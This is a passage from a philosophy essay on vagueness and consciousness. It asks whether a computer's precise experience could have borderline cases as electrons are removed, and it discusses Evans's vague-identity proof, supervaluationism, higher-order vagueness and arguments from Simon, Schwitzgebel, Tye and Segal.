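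Let *F* be the most specific phenomenal property she has. If every property is precise, she definitely has *F*. Representationalists think that having *F* goes with perceptually attributing a certain property *G*, which must include a colour. If this connection is definite, she definitely attributes *G*, so there is a colour property that she definitely attributes, which contradicts the account of the middle cases.

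The conflict between the precision premise and borderline cases of implementation has the same form, with implementation in place of representation.

Perkins and Bayne think representationalists could respond in two ways. They could accept that there are vague properties, or they could say that representationalism is true but not definitely true, though Perkins and Bayne think this would make it deeply mysterious. The second response doesn't help a digital functionalist. If *M* remains precise, it still ends at one exact removal, and the functionalist has only added that it is unsettled whether *C* ends there too.

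Perkins and Bayne's claim that phenomenal properties are precise doesn't help Pruss much either. They derive it from the view that *all* properties are precise, and they say the claim has no other motivation. On that view, the property that "seeing blue" stands for is as precise as *M*, and "seeing blue" is vague because several precise properties are candidates for what it stands for. Pruss needs a reason to think that "being in *M*" has only one candidate.

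### Evans's proof

Pruss says that his belief in definite facts about exact sameness is "the intuition underlying my argument". He doesn't argue for it, but a famous one-page proof might supply the missing argument. Evans (1978), in *Can There Be Vague Objects?*, considers the idea that the world itself contains objects with fuzzy boundaries, so that some identity statements have no determinate truth value. Let *a* and *b* be names for which "*a* = *b*" is such a statement.

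1. ∇(*a* = *b*). This is the assumption.
2. *b* has the property of being something of which it is indeterminate whether it is *a*. (This restates line 1 as a fact about *b*.)
3. Not ∇(*a* = *a*). There is nothing indeterminate about whether *a* is itself.
4. *a* lacks the property that line 2 gives to *b*.
5. So *a* is not *b*. This follows by Leibniz's law, according to which identical things have all the same properties.

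Line 5 doesn't quite contradict the assumption yet, although Evans says it does. Line 1 implies that *a* is not *definitely* distinct from *b*, but line 5 states only that they are distinct. In a closing remark, Evans adds that if "definitely" obeys a logic as strong as the system S5, we can put "definitely" in front of each line and reach "definitely, *a* is not *b*", which does contradict line 1. Barz (2016), in *A Note on a Remark of Evans*, agrees that the original argument is incomplete and offers a different repair, which he considers more promising. Perkins needs a weaker assumption than S5. He thinks that if identity is ever vague, it must be definitely vague in at least one case, and that this is enough to get the contradiction.

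To apply this to experiences, let *a* be *M* and let *b* be the phenomenal state of a machine that has lost 8,000 electrons. Suppose it is vague whether *b* is *M*. Then *b* has a property that *M* lacks, since it isn't vague whether *M* is *M*. So *b* is a different state from *M*. If the proof works, no phenomenal state is a borderline case of being *M*. This suggests that there is always a definite fact about whether two experiences are exactly the same, as Pruss believes.

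Priest, in *Evans' Argument and Vague Objects*, thinks that something must be wrong with the proof because vague objects obviously exist. Mount Everest, for example, has no precise boundaries. Philosophers also disagree about what Evans was trying to show. *Gareth Evans's argument against vague identity* (2003) describes two incompatible readings, one on which he meant the argument to be valid and another on which he deliberately made it invalid to show that people who believe in vague objects can't explain what is wrong with it.

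David Lewis proposed the second reading in a 1988 reply, *Vague Identity: Evans Misunderstood*. He located the mistake in the step from line 1 to line 2. If it is unsettled which thing the name *b* stands for, line 1 can be true even if no object has the property in line 2.

Perkins explains this by comparison with the number of planets. There are eight planets, but there might have been more or fewer, so it is contingent that the number of planets is eight. It doesn't follow that some number is only contingently eight, since eight couldn't have been nine. The phrase "the number of planets" picks out different numbers in different possible circumstances.

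His next case involves vagueness. Let "Fuzzy" name the last small number, the one that is small although the next isn't. Since it is vague where the small numbers stop, it is vague whether Fuzzy is 20. But no number is a borderline case of being 20. The candidates for Fuzzy are 18, 19, 20 and so on, and each either definitely is 20 or definitely isn't.

"The phenomenal state of the machine after 8,000 removals" may work like "Fuzzy". It may have several candidates, one of which is *M*. Each candidate definitely is *M* or definitely isn't, as Evans's proof requires, and it can still be vague whether the machine is in *M*. The proof and the precision premise are about different relations:

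- For any phenomenal states *x* and *y*, it is not vague whether *x* = *y*.
- For any machine *z*, it is not vague whether *z* is in *M*.

To get from the first to the second, Pruss would have to add the premise that every machine is definitely in one particular total phenomenal state, or definitely in none. The argument would then be valid, because if a machine is definitely in state *x*, and *x* definitely is or definitely isn't *M*, then the machine is definitely in *M* or definitely not. But anyone who believes in borderline cases of *M* will reject that premise, so Evans's proof can't persuade them.

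His proof doesn't settle comparisons between two machines either. No mass is a borderline case of being another mass, but it can still be vague whether Ann and another person have exactly the same mass, because of the flake.

### The same machine on three theories of vagueness

The stored-bit example helps to compare what different theories imply. Suppose that *M* depends on a bit that starts as a 0, and that each missing electron raises its voltage by 0.16 millivolts, as before. Suppose also that three of the gates reading this bit switch at 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 volts, and that these voltages are equally good candidates for where the 0 ends. The last removals before the voltage reaches these points are the 7,489th, the 8,738th and the 9,986th. For theories that use degrees of truth, suppose that the degree to which it is true that the bit is a 0 falls evenly from 1 after 7,489 removals to 0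 after 9,987.

| Electrons removed | Unsettled meaning | Degrees of truth | Unsettled facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | "In *M*" is true on all three ways of drawing the line | 1 | The machine is in *M* |
| 8,000 | True on two of the three | About 0.8 | Reality doesn't settle whether it is in *M* |
| 9,000 | True on one of the three | About 0.4 | Reality doesn't settle whether it is in *M* |
| 10,000 | False on all three | 0 | The machine is not in *M* |

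Supervaluationists treat the end of *M* like the smallest heap. They hold that *M* definitely ends at some removal, but that no particular removal is definitely the one that ends it. Perkins and Bayne note that some supervaluationists now allow a statement to be true without being definitely true. This theory suits functionalists because it posits no hidden facts about the machine. At 1.4 volts, the voltage is settled, and so is how each gate will respond, apart from chance. The only thing left undecided is which of several precise physical properties "being in *M*" stands for.

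Pruss could object that what it is like to be the machine doesn't depend on anyone's decision about words. Functionalists can agree that no decision would change the machine. They deny that there is a further fact about its experience, beyond how it is organised, that a decision could get wrong. Someone who thinks that introspection acquaints us directly with *M*, so that the word "*M*" definitely stands for one property, will find this hard to believe. But that person already thinks of experience in a way that is hard to reconcile with functionalism.

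Degree theorists can explain why each removal seems harmless. Each one lowers the degree of truth of "the machine is in *M*" by only about 0.0004, so "if it is in *M* now, it will be in *M* after one more removal" is always about 0.9996 true, but the losses add up over 2,498 removals. A degree of 0.4 doesn't mean that the blue is 60 per cent fainter, because a fainter blue would be a different experience, and "the machine is in *M*" would then be completely false.

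If the facts themselves are unsettled, even a perfectly precise language couldn't describe the machine at 1.4 volts as definitely in *M* or definitely not in *M*. Some philosophers describe this as several complete, precise ways the world could be, with nothing to settle which is actual. They can use Lewis's answer to Evans, because if reality doesn't settle which state the machine is in, it doesn't settle which state "the machine's state" refers to.

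Perkins, however, argues against treating *M* as a vague property. Let *Q* be the property of implementing *C* with the line between 0 and 1 drawn at exactly 1.4 volts. If *M* is vague, it is presumably vague whether *M* and *Q* belong to exactly the same possible machines. Many philosophers think that properties which belong to the same things in every possible situation are the same property. If so, it is vague whether *M* is *Q*. Unsettled reference can't explain this vagueness, because people who believe in vague properties think "*M*" definitely stands for one of them, so it is the kind of vague identity Evans ruled out. A believer in vague properties can avoid this conclusion by denying that such properties are always identical, as some philosophers do for other reasons. They think that being red differs from being red and such that 2 + 2 = 4, although nothing could have one property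 without the other.

A borderline case of *M* remains odd on all of these theories. Suppose the bit makes the difference between seeing blue and seeing orange. At 1.4 volts the machine isn't seeing a colour in between, because that would be a third experience, and no computational state of the machine corresponds to it. It isn't seeing a flickering mixture either. A supervaluationist can say that the machine is definitely seeing blue or orange, but not that it is definitely seeing blue or that it is definitely seeing orange. There may be no definite description of the machine's experience beyond "blue or orange", whereas a patch between blue and purple has an exact shade and only the words for it are vague.

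This is the best reason to share Pruss's intuition, and it is a serious problem for the functionalist, but it doesn't prove the intuition correct. The digital functionalist had already agreed, before *M* came up, that the experience depends on a 0 or a 1, and one would expect that account to give no definite answer for a voltage between the two.

### Borderline cases of the borderline

In the table, "the machine is in *M*" is true on all three ways of drawing the line after 7,489 removals, but not after 7,490. Losing a single electron therefore takes the machine from being definitely in *M* to being a borderline case. Degrees of truth give the same result, because the degree first falls below 1 at an exact removal. Pruss could repeat his complaint here and say that it is just as implausible for one electron to end *definite M* as it is for one electron to end *M*.

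Functionalists can answer that the table is too tidy. It may be vague which gates count, or exactly which number measures the degree of truth, and then it is vague where the borderline cases begin. This is higher-order vagueness. Applied to *M*, a sharp line between the definite and the borderline cases would need some *n* for which

ΔΔ*M*(*n*) and Δ(not Δ*M*(*n* + 1)).

Classical logic guarantees a weaker claim, that there is a last *n* for which Δ*M*(*n*) is true. This is the same distinction as the earlier one between *M* having a last machine and *M* having a sharp boundary. There may be a last machine that is definitely in *M*, even if no machine is definitely the last such machine.

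This answer isn't available in S5, where whatever is definite is definitely definite, and whatever isn't definite is definitely not definite. Both halves of the displayed claim then hold at the last machine that is definitely in *M*, so the sharp line comes back. A functionalist who relies on higher-order vagueness therefore has to reject S5, the logic Evans mentioned when he completed his proof. Perkins's version of the proof needs only a weaker logic, which leaves room for higher-order vagueness.

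A critic might look for a sharp edge by considering all the levels at once. Call a machine *absolutely* in *M* if it is definitely in *M*, definitely definitely in *M*, and so on without end. By classical logic, some machine is the last one absolutely in *M*. On the usual assumptions, that machine is also definitely absolutely in *M*, because the definition already includes every further "definitely". The next machine only has to fail at some level, and it may be vague whether it does. Without a further principle like the one in S5, it doesn't follow that the next machine is definitely not absolutely in *M*, so the edge is sharp on one side at most.

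The functionalist's position is therefore consistent, but it requires vagueness at every level. If the vagueness stops at some level, that level has an exact boundary, and Pruss can ask why the boundary falls where it does.

### Shades that look alike

A well-known puzzle, the phenomenal sorites, suggests that introspection isn't fine enough to settle whether *M* has an exact end. In the puzzle, a row of a hundred coloured patches runs from blue to purple in very small steps. Each patch seems to look the same as the one beside it, but the first and the last look obviously different.

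If the first patch gives exactly the same colour experience as the second, the second exactly the same as the third, and so on, then the first gives exactly the same experience as the last. But the first and last patches look different, so either some neighbours don't really look the same, or two things can look the same without producing exactly the same experience.

Delia Graff Fara (2001), in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites*, takes the first option. She argues that if two things look the same, then the way they look is the same, so if all neighbours in the row looked the same, the two ends would too. Since the ends look different, some neighbours must look different. She thinks that people who claim their own experience shows otherwise have misunderstood continuity or the limits of our ability to discriminate, or are making tendentious claims about what the experience is like.

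Lee's regions offer another explanation. Suppose three patches produce experiences whose hue regions run from 0 to 10, from 6 to 16 and from 12 to 22. The first region overlaps with the second and the second with the third, so a person can't be sure from experience alone that either pair differs in colour. The first and third don't overlap, so the person can be sure that those two differ. All three experiences are still distinct, because no two regions are the same.

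On both accounts, a person can go from one exact experience to another without noticing. Block similarly says that two patches' looking the same is evidence, but not proof, that the experiences are the same. If atoms were removed from someone's brain, *M* might end while the person sincerely reported that nothing had changed. This helps Pruss, because nobody can then refute a sharp boundary by pointing out that no one would notice it. He also accepts that reports are poor evidence about exact sameness. He describes a relative with partial red-green colourblindness who once said that some bricks looked "reddish green". Pruss takes this to suggest that the relative's experiences of red and green differ from his own, but calls his thoughts on the matter speculative.

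The puzzle also weakens one source of support for the precision premise, the intuition that when someone attends to an experience and thinks "exactly *this*", any other system must definitely have that experience or definitely lack it. If people can't tell an experience apart from its nearest neighbours, attending to it doesn't show that "this" has only one candidate. Pruss could reply that people can point at something without being able to tell it apart from other things. Someone who points at one of two indistinguishable coins still points at that coin. But that works because there are definitely two coins and the finger is definitely aimed at one of them. With an experience, the functionalist can deny that there is always exactly one state for "this" to pick out.

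## Whether it can be vague that any experience is present

A drifting bit can determine whether a machine experiences blue or orange, and it could also determine whether the machine has any experience at all. Suppose a machine is in *M* while the bit is 0 and has no experience once the bit is 1. When the bit is at 1.4 volts, it may be vague whether the machine is conscious, meaning in any phenomenal state at all. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness can have such borderline cases.

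### From borderline consciousness to borderline *M*

Nothing can be in *M* without being conscious, so anything definitely in *M* is definitely conscious. If it is vague whether a machine is conscious, the machine isn't definitely in *M*.

A borderline conscious machine might still be definitely *not* in *M*. Suppose *M* is an experience of blue, and the bit determines whether the machine experiences a faint smell or nothing. At 1.4 volts it is vague whether the machine is conscious, but it definitely isn't seeing blue. For a borderline conscious machine to be a borderline case of *M*, *M* has to be the only experience it could be having. Then "the machine is conscious" and "the machine is in *M*" are definitely equivalent, so by the principle Perkins proves, one is vague exactly when the other is.

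| What the bit decides between | Is the machine conscious at 1.4 volts? | Is it in *M*? |
|---|---|---|
| *M* and no experience | Vague | Vague |
| A faint smell and no experience | Vague | Definitely not |
| *M* and an experience of orange | Definitely | Vague |

If consciousness has no borderline cases, a machine cannot be on the borderline between having *M* and having no experience, but a machine on the borderline between *M* and an experience of orange may still be possible. Pruss therefore needs more than the claim that consciousness has no borderline cases.

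He needs it quite generally. *M* can be any maximally precise state, so the precision premise implies that, for each such state, a machine is either definitely in it or definitely not in it. If the machine is definitely in one of them, it is definitely conscious. If, for each state, it is definitely not in that state, then it is definitely not conscious, assuming that every conscious thing is in some such state and that if each of these facts is definite, so is their conjunction. On those assumptions, a single borderline case of consciousness, in a computer or a snail, would refute the precision premise.

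### Why consciousness seems to be all or nothing

People who think consciousness is precise often compare it to a light. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon grants that a light can be bright or dim but says the lamp is on if it gives any light at all. Experience can likewise be faint, confused or dreamlike, but someone who has any experience at all is conscious. On this view, differences in intensity don't imply that "she is conscious" can be partly true.

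Michael Antony turned this intuition into an argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). He sets out four necessary conditions for conceiving of borderline cases and argues that the concept of a conscious state fails some of them. As Schwitzgebel explains in *Borderline consciousness* (2023), the main idea is that anyone competent with a vague concept must be able to imagine a series from clear non-cases to clear cases in which some part or property gradually changes, such as the amount of hair in the case of baldness. For consciousness, this property can't be having a point of view or felt qualities, because anything that has these is already conscious. Antony thinks it can't be physical or functional organisation either, because our concept of consciousness is neutral between materialism, dualism and idealism, so the concept alone doesn't imply that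 enough organisation makes a thing conscious.

Simon agrees with the conclusion but thinks Antony's requirement is either too weak or too strong. As Antony states it, a concept could meet the requirement through something trivial, such as the fact that everything in the series exists. If the gradual change must also explain why one thing is a clear case and another a borderline one, then even "bald" might turn out not to be vague, an objection Simon cites from Brogaard.

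Simon's own argument starts with a requirement on individual borderline cases. In a room of ordinary-sized European men, a man of 5 feet 10 is a borderline case of "tall", and his height explains why. Anyone who has fully mastered the word and knows his height can see it. Simon calls a description like "5 feet 10" a positive characterisation. "Borderline case of 'tall'" is also true of the man, but it only states that he is borderline, without showing why. The argument then runs:

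1. Every borderline case of a term has a positive characterisation.
2. From that description and the rules for using the term, one could work out by reasoning alone that the case is borderline.
3. Zombies, creatures physically just like conscious beings but with no experience, are conceivable. So from a purely physical or functional description, even a master of the word "conscious" couldn't rule out by reasoning alone that everything is definitely a zombie.
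4. Nothing that is a borderline case of consciousness is definitely a zombie. So no physical or functional description can be a positive characterisation of one.
5. No other description is a positive characterisation of one either.
6. So "conscious" has no borderline cases.

Steps 3 and 4 exclude most of the examples people have suggested, such as a brain whose neurons gradually move apart, or a signal about to reach the rest of the brain. They also exclude "a machine with a bit at 1.4 volts".

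Simon defends step 5 by going through the alternatives. He considers descriptions of someone falling asleep, or of someone who hears quieter and quieter sounds until they are no longer sure they heard anything, but these are consistent with a sharp cut-off that nobody can find. He also considers a creature that definitely feels either pain or nothing, although it is vague whether it feels pain. This is the same case as the machine that is borderline between *M* and nothing, with pain in place of *M*. Simon answers that this only moves the problem, because we would then need a positive characterisation of borderline pain that excludes every other feeling, and that is just as hard to find.

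Simon's conclusion doesn't rule out a machine whose experience is borderline between *M* and orange. He accepts that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle, since an experience is definitely present. But Pruss could adapt the argument by replacing zombies with "inverts", imaginary physical duplicates of us that see orange where we see blue. If inverts are conceivable, then no physical description of the machine lets anyone rule out by reasoning alone that it is definitely not in *M*. Describing the experience instead wouldn't help, because any other exact shade is definitely not *M*. So there would be no positive characterisation of a borderline case of *M*, and by step 1 *M* would have no borderline cases. This would support the precision premise directly, which Simon's own argument doesn't do.

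Even the adapted argument would give Pruss less than he needs, because Simon distinguishes vagueness from other ways a question can lack a definite answer. Saul Kripke described a sceptical argument that nothing about us settles exactly what we mean by "plus". If that is right, "plus" is indeterminate, but Simon wouldn't call it vague, because competent speakers couldn't be expected to notice the indeterminacy. He leaves open that "conscious" is indeterminate in a similar way. But Pruss needs a sharp boundary, which requires a definite fact at every point in the removal sequence, so indeterminacy of any kind would rule it out. A functionalist could therefore accept Simon's whole argument and still hold that nothing settles whether the machine at 1.4 volts is conscious.

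Simon also allows a possible exception for Russellian monism, the view that physics describes how matter behaves but not what it is like in itself, and that its inner nature explains consciousness. He thinks that if we had concepts for those inner natures, we might be able to describe borderline cases that we can't describe now.

### What attending to an experience reveals

Property dualists think conscious experiences are non-physical properties of physical things. Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, argues that property dualists who also think vagueness is a feature of language must hold that it can never be vague whether a thing is conscious.

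If vagueness is linguistic, "conscious" is vague only if there are several precise properties it could stand for. If our concept of consciousness also reveals what consciousness is, as these dualists think, we should be able to discover those candidates just by thinking. The candidates for "bald" are easy to list: having fewer than 5,000 hairs, fewer than 5,001, and so on. But nobody seems able to list slightly stricter and slightly looser ways of there being something it is like to be a creature, which suggests that "conscious" has only one candidate. Goff ends up endorsing panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature.

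In later work that Schwitzgebel discusses, Goff says that when we attend to a conscious state and form a concept of it based only on that attention, the concept reveals the state's essence. This would help Pruss more than a claim about consciousness in general, since *M* is a particular conscious state. If attention reveals exactly what *M* is, "exactly *this*" seems to have only one possible referent.

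Schwitzgebel isn't convinced that knowing an essence settles the borderline cases. The essence of gold may be having 79 protons in the nucleus, but someone who knows this may have no idea what to say about protons held at an intermediate distance from one another. A digital functionalist has a more basic objection. If what makes a state *M* is a pattern of 0s and 1s, then looking at a blue wall and attending to the experience doesn't reveal its essence, because nobody has ever discovered a pattern of 0s and 1s that way. Perkins also argues that strong versions of dualism can't accommodate borderline consciousness. Like Goff's argument, this gives dualists a reason to think consciousness is precise, and most functionalists aren't dualists. (A dualist who thinks that laws of nature connect experience with computation might find the precision premise harder to avoid.)

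In *Materialism and Mental Manyism* (2025), Segal argues that consciousness is precise, and his argument doesn't depend on dualism. He thinks that anything vague must come in degrees. Being a tree does, since some shrub early in the history of trees was less of a tree than the one in a front garden. But he thinks a creature can't be conscious to a greater degree than another, in the sense of there being something it is like to be it. Schwitzgebel has a reply to a similar worry. Cars, bicycles and scooters all seem to be vehicles to exactly the same extent, yet a motor home without its wheels is a borderline vehicle. Consciousness may likewise seem not to come in degrees because we only think about clear cases.

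The test is even less helpful for *M*. Having exactly 40 members doesn't come in degrees either, yet it was vague whether the village club had exactly 40.

### Four options

Schwitzgebel argues that consciousness has borderline cases by ruling out three alternatives: nothing is conscious, everything is, or there is a sharp line between the conscious and the non-conscious.

He thinks the extreme answers don't avoid the choice between a sharp line and a vague one. If every electron is conscious, there is still the question of whether every pair of electrons is conscious too, even when they are in different galaxies. If every collection of particles in the observable universe counts, a single particle in someone's body belongs to something like 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ conscious systems. Most panpsychists will want to say that only some collections are conscious, so they need a boundary. People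 who deny that anything is conscious usually have some theory-laden notion of consciousness in mind. They will still want a word for whatever separates waking people from stones, and that word will also have a boundary.

So could the boundary be sharp? Most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares a piece of information. A sharp line might still exist if consciousness arrived suddenly at a certain point, as ice does when water freezes. But when water freezes, many of its properties change at once. Schwitzgebel finds no such sudden and wide-ranging change in every case of falling asleep or going under anaesthetic, in the development of a foetus, or between one species and the next. Someone could reply that consciousness appears suddenly while memory, attention and behaviour hardly change, but then it would seem to make almost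 no difference to anything. (Freezing isn't instantaneous either, so even a transition like that would have borderline moments.)

The first consciousness could instead be tiny but definitely present, just as having one penny is definitely different from having no money. But it is hard to find an animal with so little experience. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably sees more than a single grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails. An animal with only the simplest possible experience would have to be so simple that counting it as conscious would bring us close to panpsychism again.

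Some of Schwitzgebel's case against a sharp start to consciousness applies less well to *M*, and so does not count against a sharp end to every *M*. A very slight change of shade is enough to end *M*, so we wouldn't expect the machine's memory or behaviour to change suddenly when *M* ends, and the machine could be as complicated as we liked. But if Schwitzgebel is right that borderline consciousness exists, the precision premise is false as a general claim, and Pruss would have to explain why *M* is an exception.

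Digital functionalism also differs from the theories Schwitzgebel has in mind, because a computational state doesn't come in degrees. A digital functionalist who believes in borderline consciousness has to explain it by borderline cases of implementation.

### Imagining half an experience

The main objection to borderline consciousness is that we can't imagine it. We can imagine that a snail has some experience, however dim, or that it has none. When we try to imagine something in between, we end up imagining one or the other.

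Schwitzgebel admits that the objection is very intuitive, but thinks it asks for something contradictory. We can imagine what a state is like only if there is something it is definitely like, and a borderline state is by definition not definitely like anything. He compares this to looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only men who are definitely bald. The filter would hide all the borderline cases, so failing to see any wouldn't show that none exist.

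The review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives another explanation. Thomas Nagel pointed out that one way to imagine an experience is to put ourselves in a state that resembles it. If we did this with a borderline experience, our imagining would be only borderline conscious, so it would be at best a borderline success.

The reviewer cites Geoffrey Hall's *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2023) for a detailed treatment of how vagueness in consciousness could prevent us from definitely knowing about its borderline cases. Suppose that knowing from the inside what state we are in requires experiencing that state. If it is vague whether we have the experience, it is also vague whether we have the knowledge. We could then never definitely recognise a borderline case from the inside, even if we passed through one every night while falling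 asleep. Schwitzgebel says that Hall's criticism of Antony and Simon depends mainly on the logic of vagueness and its relation to knowledge, whereas his own concerns what we can reasonably demand of imagination.

Schwitzgebel thinks that Antony and Simon show at most that our concept of consciousness is incomplete. In 1500, people referred to gold, planets and living things without knowing much about them. They may well have thought that a range of substances lay between lead and gold but that nothing lay between the living and the dead. The reviewer also points out that many people in the nineteenth century would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they thought life required a vital force, which a thing either had or lacked. We now accept viruses as borderline cases. Perhaps we think of consciousness as all or nothing because, without fully realizing it, we picture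 it as an extra non-physical ingredient.

Tye rejects the comparison. He argues that it would be absurd to find out that there had never been any experience, while it was not absurd to find out that there had never been any vital force. The reviewer answers that we would not have to deny that experience exists, only give up a mistaken belief about what it involves.

These replies work well for the machine that is borderline between *M* and no experience, because there is no definite experience to imagine. They work less well for the machine that is borderline between *M* and orange, which is definitely conscious, so it seems fair to ask what its experience is like. The functionalist has to answer that the machine's experience is definitely some particular way, although there is no particular way that it definitely is. Supervaluationists say the same about the size of the smallest heap. But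 a heap has no point of view, and many people will feel that an experience has to be some definite way for whoever is having it.

### What the word "conscious" stands for

Borderline cases might also arise because it is unsettled what kind of property "conscious" refers to. David Papineau, as Schwitzgebel describes his view, compares the word to a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. The word could have meant anything with that appearance and use, or only a substance from whales. When traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same, the word's earlier use probably didn't settle whether it applied to the new product.

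In humans, a certain functional organisation always comes with a certain kind of brain activity. The word "conscious" could refer to either. A silicon copy of a person would have the organisation but not the brain activity, so there might be no definite answer to whether it was conscious. *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (Chin 2015) defends a view that Schwitzgebel considers similar.

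If Papineau is right, Pruss's computer could be a borderline case before anyone removes an atom, because it isn't made of neurons. The argument would then fail because it assumes that the sequence starts with a machine in *M*, and the exact voltage of a bit would be irrelevant. This doesn't help digital functionalists, because they hold that computational states are enough for experience, and Papineau thinks nothing settles whether they are. Schwitzgebel doubts that there is much indeterminacy of this kind. He thinks that seeing, feeling pain and consciously thinking have one obvious property in common, and that "conscious" refers to it.

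### A sharp element in a vague state

In a blog post, *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Schwitzgebel recalls that Tye once defended the view that consciousness is vague, though not in detail. One of Tye's examples was a listener who hears fainter and fainter sounds. In his 2021 book, Tye says that the listener is definitely conscious throughout and ends up hearing silence, which is still an auditory experience.

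Tye now thinks there is a sharp element in consciousness, which he calls consciousness*. He attributes it to all the basic constituents of matter, such as electrons. It has no content of its own. When particles form a state that represents something and is ready to guide action and thought, they pass consciousness* on to that state. The particles in a rock form no such state, so the rock isn't conscious. Tye compares this to a play in which every act is elegant, but the whole may or may not be, depending on how the acts fit together.

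Tye admits that it can be vague whether particles are arranged in the right way. Schwitzgebel takes this to mean that it can still be vague whether an animal is conscious. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reads Tye as holding that consciousness* is either definitely passed on or definitely not. The reviewer objects that some borderline arrangements would then receive it while almost identical ones would not. Tye had rejected more ordinary physicalist theories because they required this kind of arbitrary line.

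Even if consciousness* is perfectly sharp, that doesn't make *M* sharp. On Tye's theory, consciousness* is the same in every particle and every experience, and seeing red differs from seeing green because of what the two experiences represent. So a machine could definitely have consciousness* even if it was vague which colour it represented, and therefore vague whether it was in *M*.

### Too many machines in *M*

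Removing an atom also raises the question of how many conscious things there are. A computer has no exact edge, because some atoms on its surface are neither clearly part of it nor clearly not. Two collections of atoms can differ only in whether they include one of these surface atoms. That atom has nothing to do with the computation, so if one collection is in *M*, a digital functionalist has good reason to say that the other is too. There are millions of such collections on one desk, so it looks as though millions of subjects are seeing blue.

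Unger raised this problem in 1980 for things such as clouds and in 2004 for minds. It matters little if there are strictly speaking millions of clouds in one place, but Segal argues that minds are different because each has interests of its own. If there are millions of conscious people where we think there is one, then anyone who goes bungee jumping risks millions of lives. Segal uses the problem against materialism about people, the view that we are wholly material objects, and argues that two common solutions to the problem for trees don't work for minds.

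Supervaluationists say that exactly one of the overlapping collections is a tree, although it is unsettled which. Segal has three objections to saying the same about conscious beings. First, if "conscious" has no borderline cases, each collection is definitely conscious or definitely not. If one is definitely conscious, so are the others, since they hardly differ from it. Second, even if "conscious" is vague, nothing in its meaning prevents two overlapping things from both being conscious, just as two overlapping things can both be blue. Third, when someone thinks "I am conscious", "I" refers definitely to whoever is thinking it, whereas it can be unsettled which of many candidates a tree's name refers to.

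Others say that a tree is a single object with fuzzy boundaries. Suppose a person is such an object, and that exact collections of particles also exist in the same place. Call one of these collections Me23.

1. I am definitely conscious.
2. It is indeterminate whether I am Me23.
3. If it is indeterminate whether *x* is *y*, and *x* definitely has some property, then *y* doesn't definitely lack it.
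4. So Me23 isn't definitely unconscious.
5. Everything is either definitely conscious or definitely not.
6. So Me23 is definitely conscious.

The same goes for Me24 and the rest, so the fuzzy person has millions of conscious companions. (Segal restricts step 3 to properties that don't involve vagueness, so that Evans's proof doesn't rule out step 2.) One could deny that the exact objects exist, as Peter van Inwagen does. Segal replies that if people are fuzzy objects, it isn't definitely false that the exact ones exist. It then isn't definitely false that there are millions of conscious beings in the chair, which he finds nearly as bad as the original conclusion.

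Step 5 of the argument assumes that consciousness is precise, so the argument can't be used to support that claim. If "conscious" is replaced with "in *M*", step 5 becomes the precision premise, and the argument implies that millions of exact neighbours of fuzzy-edged machines are in *M*. Functionalists can take this as a further reason to reject precision, since doing so would let them use the solution based on fuzzy objects. The solution based on unsettled meaning would still face Segal's other two objections.

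### Whether either side begs the question

Simon can rely on zombies without assuming dualism, because he needs only the claim that they are conceivable, not that they are possible. Many functionalists accept that zombies are conceivable, just as water without hydrogen is conceivable to someone who hasn't learned any chemistry. Functionalists who think that the causal role of pain is part of what "pain" means have more reason to complain that he assumes dualism, because they deny that zombies are even conceivable.

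The requirement that every borderline case has a positive characterisation is a bigger problem. Simon considers the hypothesis that consciousness is brain activity oscillating roughly 40 times a second. "Roughly" is vague, so some brain activity would be a borderline case of it and therefore, it seems, a borderline case of consciousness. He replies that this description doesn't count, because it implies that the case is borderline without showing it. A digital functionalist gives the same kind of description of the drifting bit, saying that the machine is a borderline case of implementing a certain computation and that being in *M* consists in implementing it. If both claims are definitely true, the machine is a borderline case of *M*, whether or not the description shows a competent speaker why. Simon supports his requirement with ordinary words such as "tall", so he isn't simply assuming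 that functionalism is false. But functionalists have a principled reason to expect an exception here, because on their view finding out what consciousness is takes a scientific discovery, not just mastery of a word.

Schwitzgebel assumes mainstream naturalism, and he acknowledges that someone convinced that borderline consciousness is impossible could reject naturalism instead. Antony's earlier paper, *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argues for a conditional about what would follow if our concept were sharp and correct, and either side could use it. Pruss and the functionalists can therefore agree that precise consciousness fits badly with functionalism and still disagree about which to give up.

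Our failure to imagine borderline cases is weak evidence about whether consciousness is precise or vague. We would fail if it is precise, because there would be nothing to imagine, but we would also expect to fail if it is vague, for the reasons Schwitzgebel and the reviewer give. The failure counts for somewhat more when the machine is on the border between blue and orange, because functionalists can't explain the failure by saying that the machine may have no experience.

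## Whether a sharp boundary would be arbitrary

Suppose the precision premise is true, so that vagueness can't blur the end of *M*. The machine with the drifting bit then has an exact last state in *M*. Let this be its state after 8,738 removals, when the bit is just below 1.4 volts. Pruss would call that boundary implausibly arbitrary, and he could mean any of three things:

- Nothing explains why *M* ends after 8,738 removals and not after 8,737.
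- One electron is too small a difference to decide whether a machine is in *M*.
- The boundary doesn't follow any natural division, such as the one between ice and water.

Some of these complaints can apply to a boundary without the others. In many countries, people can vote from their eighteenth birthday. One day makes little difference to anyone's judgement, and no natural division falls there, but the legislature's choice explains the boundary. On some mountain ridges, rain that falls a centimetre to the left ends up in a different ocean from rain that falls a centimetre to the right. The difference in position is tiny, but the ridge is a real feature of the landscape and explains the result.

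So the complaint about size is weak on its own, since small differences often have large effects. But the two raindrops take weeks to reach the sea and move further apart on the way. *M* depends on the machine's state at the time, or over a short stretch, so the difference made by a missing electron has little or no time to grow.

### An exact limit that nobody can find

Epistemicists think that even "bald" has an exact limit. According to Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994), nobody chose the number of hairs at which baldness ends. It results from how people use the word, but the connection between use and meaning is too complicated for anyone to trace. If people had used "bald" very slightly differently, the limit would have been different, but they would have made much the same guesses about it. Williamson thinks nobody can know the limit because a correct guess would be luck.

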